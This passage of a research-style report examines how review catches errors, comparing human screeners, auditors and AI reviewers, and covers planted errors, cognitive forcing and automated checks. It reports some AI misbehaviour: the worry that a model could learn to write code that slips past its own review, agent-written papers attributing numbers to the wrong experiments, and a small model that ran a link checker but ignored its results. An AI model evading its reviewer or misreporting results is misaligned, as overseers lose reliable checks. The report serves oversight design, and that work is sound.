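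This is a particular concern at OpenAI, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code. The model might learn to write code that gets past its own review, so the team compares the reviewer's comments on AI-written and human-written code. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. But an error missed in both writing and review produces no comment, so this comparison can't reveal a shared blind spot.

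OpenAI also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code, and the difference grew when it had less computing time. The reviewer may share weaknesses with the AI that wrote the code, or the bugs in AI-written code may be harder to find. The test also leaves out any bug that nobody had noticed.

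Using a reviewer from another developer is an obvious remedy, and both Sun and colleagues and Sanayei and colleagues cite research showing that models can favour their own output. The experiments by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues allow a rough test of how much a shared developer matters. Their critic was always one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and so were two of the seven models whose work it reviewed.

| Average gain in tasks solved from adding the critic, in percentage points | Qwen authors | Other authors |
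|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.6 | 6.5 |

The Qwen author models gained more than the others on one benchmark and less on the other, so the critic wasn't consistently worse at helping models from its own family. This is weak evidence, because the models differed in how much room they had to improve. The Qwen models also gained more than most from simple reminders on Terminal-Bench, so they may just respond well to any prompt to check their work.

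Using reviewers from different developers won't help when they all depend on the same faulty information. In part of the archive study, Jeffries had verifiers judge only answers from other companies' models. The verifiers still accepted 92% to 95% of the false answers that came from three of the four kinds of misleading output. The four judges in the RFC test came from three companies, and the same incomplete record misled all of them. They made 19 catches in total, so at least five of the 24 outdated citations would have got past the whole panel, even if no two judges had caught the same one. A fifth judge that read the same record might well have missed those five too, but a program that checked the publisher's full index would have caught them all.

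## Trials of ways to get checks done

Review stops an error only if the reviewer makes the check and finds the error, and someone then acts on the finding. A remedy can improve any of these steps, and one that only helps people who were already checking can easily be mistaken for one that gets more checks done. Making checks easier can raise the check rate, as the maze experiments suggest. Researchers have also tried planting errors, making reviewers answer for their decisions, and holding back a machine's advice until the person has thought about the question. Other remedies have a program run the check every time, so the reviewer can't skip it.

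### False threats in real baggage

Real bombs and guns almost never pass through an airport's X-ray machines, and people miss targets most often when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it; otherwise, someone searches the bag. The system records which fake threats each screener finds and misses. In the European Union, screeners whose scores fall below a threshold must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

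In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw 1.2 million fake threats in 2.9% of bags. In covert tests, the airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who were better at finding fake threats were also better at finding the real items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher than another on the fakes had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. At that rate, a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 85% of the real items, compared with 79% for an average screener.

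Fake threats are therefore useful for measuring detection, but these records can't show whether using them improves it, because every screener saw them. Average scores rose over the four years, but screeners may have become more skilled or just learned to recognise the images. Each type of machine drew on a library of about 1,000 images, and the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year.

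Some fakes also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 of these images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to find. The effect was small. The researchers estimate that without these flaws, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% instead of 11.7% of fake threats.

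The best evidence that planting targets improves detection comes from students searching for letters. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was, detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Misses fell by about a quarter, with no clear change in false alarms. Another experiment suggested that the improvement came from students' belief that targets were more common, rather than from the feedback alone.

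The benefit didn't spread to other targets. When every planted target was a T, students found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os. The effect on airport screeners could also be much smaller, because the researchers planted targets in a quarter of all displays in their second experiment, while airports plant them in 1% to 4% of bags.

These findings all concern the detection rate, because the students had to search each display before answering. Fake threats could also raise the check rate by exposing screeners who pass bags without checking them, but neither the airport records nor the letter searches measured whether they do.

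### Planting errors in an AI agent's work

An organisation could add fake dangerous commands to the requests an agent sends for approval, much as Anthropic did once per session in its tester study. Approving a fake command must do no harm. Anthropic ensured this by changing only the text of the prompt, just as an airport's fake bomb exists only on the screen. Planted bugs in code are riskier, because a reviewer who misses one approves a change that contains it. The system must then remove the bug before anyone merges the change.

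The fakes would also have to cover the kinds of error that matter. If every planted command deletes files, the letter experiments suggest that users will get better at noticing deletions but not at noticing commands that send private data to a stranger. An organisation can plant only the kinds of dangerous command it already knows about. It also needs to keep replacing the fakes, or users will learn to recognise them.

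Measuring one person's detection rate reliably takes many fakes. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend using more before an employer bases a decision about an individual on the score. If 2.9% of approval requests were fake, a user would see 100 fakes after about 3,450 requests, or nearly ten hours of reading at ten seconds each. Someone who uses an agent occasionally would take months to see that many. A company could estimate a whole team's detection rate much sooner by pooling its members' results.

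A low score on planted errors doesn't show whether the reviewer skipped the check or made it and missed the error. An organisation could find out by including some errors so obvious that anybody who read the request would refuse it. Suppose a reviewer refuses 40% of the requests with obvious planted errors and 20% of those with subtle ones. The reviewer probably reads about 40% of requests and catches about half of the subtle errors in those. This assumes the reviewer is equally likely to read both kinds of request.

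The organisation should also count how often reviewers refuse harmless requests. The airport's system did not record this properly, because its count of rejected ordinary bags included many that screeners rejected for things like oversized bottles of liquid.

Developers can plant errors to test AI reviewers too, but a good score may overstate how well a reviewer catches natural errors. Scale AI's verifier, for example, did much better on planted errors than on natural ones. Similarly, airport screeners found a larger share of fake threats than of the real items used in covert tests. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping both kinds of test, partly because a screener who learns that a bag contains no fake threat may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat at all.

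### Reviewers who must answer for their decisions

Asking people to justify their performance can make them rely less on a machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Students who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less prone to automation bias than the other students.

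Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), however, reported in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots already answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's request to explain themselves may have added little. Such a request could matter more to an online rater whose work nobody looks at again.

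Being watched may also help people who are already checking. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites a search experiment in which filming participants improved their detection overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect.

The most impressive result comes from a field experiment on auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, as Wirecard had chosen and paid EY. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which researchers randomly assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Later the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than others to report falsely that a reading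 met the legal standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the repeat measurements. It is also unclear how much auditors took more measurements, which would raise the check rate, and how much they stopped hiding bad ones, which would raise the chance that someone acts on a finding. The difference hardly matters to a regulator, because either change makes the reports more accurate, but it matters more to someone designing AI oversight, because a tired user who approves a command unread has skipped the check and isn't hiding a bad result.

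An audit also has to repeat the check itself, because records such as the Sydney nurses' signatures show only that someone signed.

### Thinking before the machine answers

A reviewer who sees an AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion. Designers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a question before they can accept an answer. The system may prompt people to make their own decision first, delay the AI's suggestion, or present questions about it.

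In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and decided which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time.

| Share who chose the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

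Forced thinking undid some of the harm of wrong advice, although participants still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, this implies that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. That is worthwhile if following bad advice is dangerous, as when it could lead to an overdose, but not if all mistakes are equally serious.

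Participants rated the forced designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5) than ordinary explanations (2.64). Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the forced designs, but they rated the two kinds of design similarly when asked whether they would like to use the system often. One researcher quoted in the article expects doctors and judges to put up with such friction, but most consumers to abandon a product that imposes it.

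Forced thinking also takes time, because someone who has to work out a full answer before seeing the AI's does the work the AI was supposed to save. This is less of a problem in medicine, where a doctor may have to think through the case anyway, than in programming, where few people would write a function themselves before reading the agent's version.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. In three tasks, the researchers had planted one error in the plan, such as a missing step. Some participants first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

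People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, significantly fewer than those who considered changes. But in these direct comparisons, no forced design did significantly better than asking no extra questions. Participants found the question about changes more helpful, even though that group accepted more faulty plans than any other, so designers who rely on user feedback could choose the wrong version.

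O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a similar tool in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. They randomly assigned doctors to diagnose written cases with or without an exercise meant to counter bias. According to PSNet's 2019 summary, the exercise did not improve the doctors' accuracy, but they believed it worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forced designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

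*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, by Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, reports a trial with medical students that came closer to measuring the check rate. The researchers taught 145 students in a 90-minute seminar to notice when they were about to stop looking too soon, and gave another 46 the same time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed cases in which the patient had two problems, such as a broken hand and a dislocated finger. After finding the first problem, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second, a difference that chance could easily explain.

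The first eight groups of students received the training and the next three did not, so the trial was not randomised. It was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. It tested whether people remember to force themselves to think, which is harder than answering an on-screen question they cannot skip. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on training than against designs that force people to think.

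Some of the successful designs may work because they make outputs easier to check, not because they make people think harder. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people received an AI's solution to a route-finding or spelling task with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. The researchers expected a partial explanation to make people think. It did reduce their acceptance of wrong solutions, but a full explanation reduced it more, probably because it made the solution easier to check.

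The order of answers also affects an AI that gives a second opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which the model listed all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Researchers made this comparison after the trial, using 58 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. A hospital that wants two independent opinions can have the doctor and the model each answer before either sees the other's diagnosis.

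### Checks that a program runs

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web links that ten AI systems cited had probably never existed. They wrote an 83-line program that tests whether a link works and, if it doesn't, looks for an old copy in an internet archive. They gave it to three models, which could check their links and replace any that failed before finishing an answer.

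| Share of links that did not work | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true figures with the program may be a little higher, because the paper elsewhere classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 89% worked or were merely blocked.

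The drop is much larger than most of the effects that researchers have achieved with human reviewers.

| Remedy | Failure that researchers counted | Change | What the remedy improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted targets in letter searches | Missed targets | Down 24% | Detection rate |
| Forced thinking about meals | Wrong choices when the AI was wrong | Down 21% | Check rate, detection rate or both |
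| Seminar for medical students | Not looking for a second diagnosis | No clear change | Nothing measurable |
| Reformed pollution audits | False reports of compliance | Down 80% | Check rate, honest reporting or both |
| Link checks by GPT-5.1 | Links that did not work | Down 96% | Check rate and action on findings |

The comparison is unfair to people because whether a link works is one of the easiest things to check about a citation. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. But nobody had been doing even this check reliably, and a program can do it for every link in a moment.

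Checking scholarly references is harder, since a program has to read a messily formatted entry and match it to a record. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the software from GPTZero, whose scan found the fabricated citations in NeurIPS papers. The software missed 691 of 2,500 false references that the researchers had created and 129 of 467 that they had found in real manuscripts, or about 28% of each. Many of these references cited real papers with a wrong author, year or journal, so the software may do better on references that a model has invented.

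Even an imperfect checker could be worth running on every submission. Suppose a conference receives 5,000 papers with 40 references each, and 1 reference in 2,000 is fake, which makes 100 fakes in all. A checker that misses 28% of fakes would catch 72 of them. If it also flagged 1% of sound references, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms, so hardly any of its alarms would be right. That would be intolerable if a reviewer had to investigate each one, or if the conference rejected the flagged papers. But if the conference asked authors to supply a link for each flagged reference when they submitted, at two minutes each, the false alarms would take about 67 hours in total, spread over thousands of authors. Reviewers would have to look only at the references for which authors couldn't supply a link.

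Software projects can do the same by running tests on every proposed change and blocking any change that fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an evaluation in which one model submitted work in every attempt, but only 44% of the submissions solved the problem according to an outside test. Requiring that test would have blocked the other 56%, even if nobody chose to check them. Most projects don't have such a complete test. In the experiment with Python programmers, for example, the compulsory tests didn't catch the billing defect.

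### A proof certified in a day

Mathematics has the most thorough automatic check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The communities, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports further computer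 checks that confirmed the result and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

No reviewer could have done this by reading, since 17 million lines at one line a second would take 197 days without a break. Lean's checker accepts a step only if it follows from the rules, so its detection rate for faulty steps is as close to 100% as any reviewer's has been. People still have to confirm that the final statement of such a proof is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof rests on no improper assumptions.

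Several things favoured a quick check. The proof was already in Lean, so nobody had to translate it before a computer could check it. The problem was among the most famous in mathematics, so anyone who found a gap in the proof would have become famous too. A community of experts already knew how to run the check and what could go wrong with it. People made several independent checks within a day, rather than leaving the work to one another as in the volunteer's dilemma.

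Lean checks a proof of a minor theorem as strictly as a proof of a famous one, and a journal or company could run it on every proof it receives. But in ordinary work, people may not check as carefully that the right thing was proved. If an AI system proves that a program is secure, somebody has to read the definition of "secure" and decide whether it is the right one. Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long ago, whereas a company's definition of security may have only two readers, who have little time for it. Lean could then correctly certify the proof even though the program is unsafe in a way the definition left out.

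### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Most automatic checks are much narrower than Lean's. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. The papers came from a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. An AI judge had examined all 135 for integrity and passed 21.

The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than made up. These numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A paper might, for example, give one model's accuracy as another's. Searching an agent's files for each number in its paper would miss most of the unsupported numbers, because this test accepts 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones.

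Suppose a paper has 100 unsupported numbers, of which 80 are misattributed and 20 appear nowhere in the source files. The search would catch the 20, plus between 4 and 10 of the misattributed ones. It would run on every number, so the check rate would be 100%, but the detection rate would be only 24% to 30%. A log entry reading "all figures found in the source files" would be true but very misleading.

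The researchers built a better checker that also tests whether the words around a number point to the right result. Human labellers judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be sound, but it certified only about 23% of claims. People traced 57% of the uncertified claims to the right source in one sample and 72% in another. An AI verifier with the same evidence recognised more of the sound claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

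For a report with 1,000 numbers, the checker would therefore certify about 230 and leave 770 for people to check, though most of those are probably correct. That saves nearly a quarter of the work. Whether anybody does the rest depends on time, pay and attention, as with any other check.

### Acting on the result

Running a check every time doesn't guarantee that the errors it finds get fixed. When Rao and colleagues gave their link checker to GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, it ran the program but often didn't act on the results and proposed the same bad links again. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of its links still didn't work. The check rate and the detection rate were both high, and the failure was entirely in the last step, correcting the links.

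Organisations can build the same failure into their software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection can stop the work. Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review was meant to be a gate, but the motion still reached the court with its errors. A court's filing system could reject any brief with a citation it cannot find, so that a lawyer in a hurry could not skip the check.

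How strictly a check should block work depends on how often it raises false alarms. It is reasonable to block every change that fails a reliable software test, because a failure usually means something is wrong. But if an organisation blocked every number that the checker in *Beyond fabrication* couldn't certify, most of the blocked numbers would be sound, and people would soon look for a way around the check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending those numbers to a person instead, who has to be given enough time to check them.
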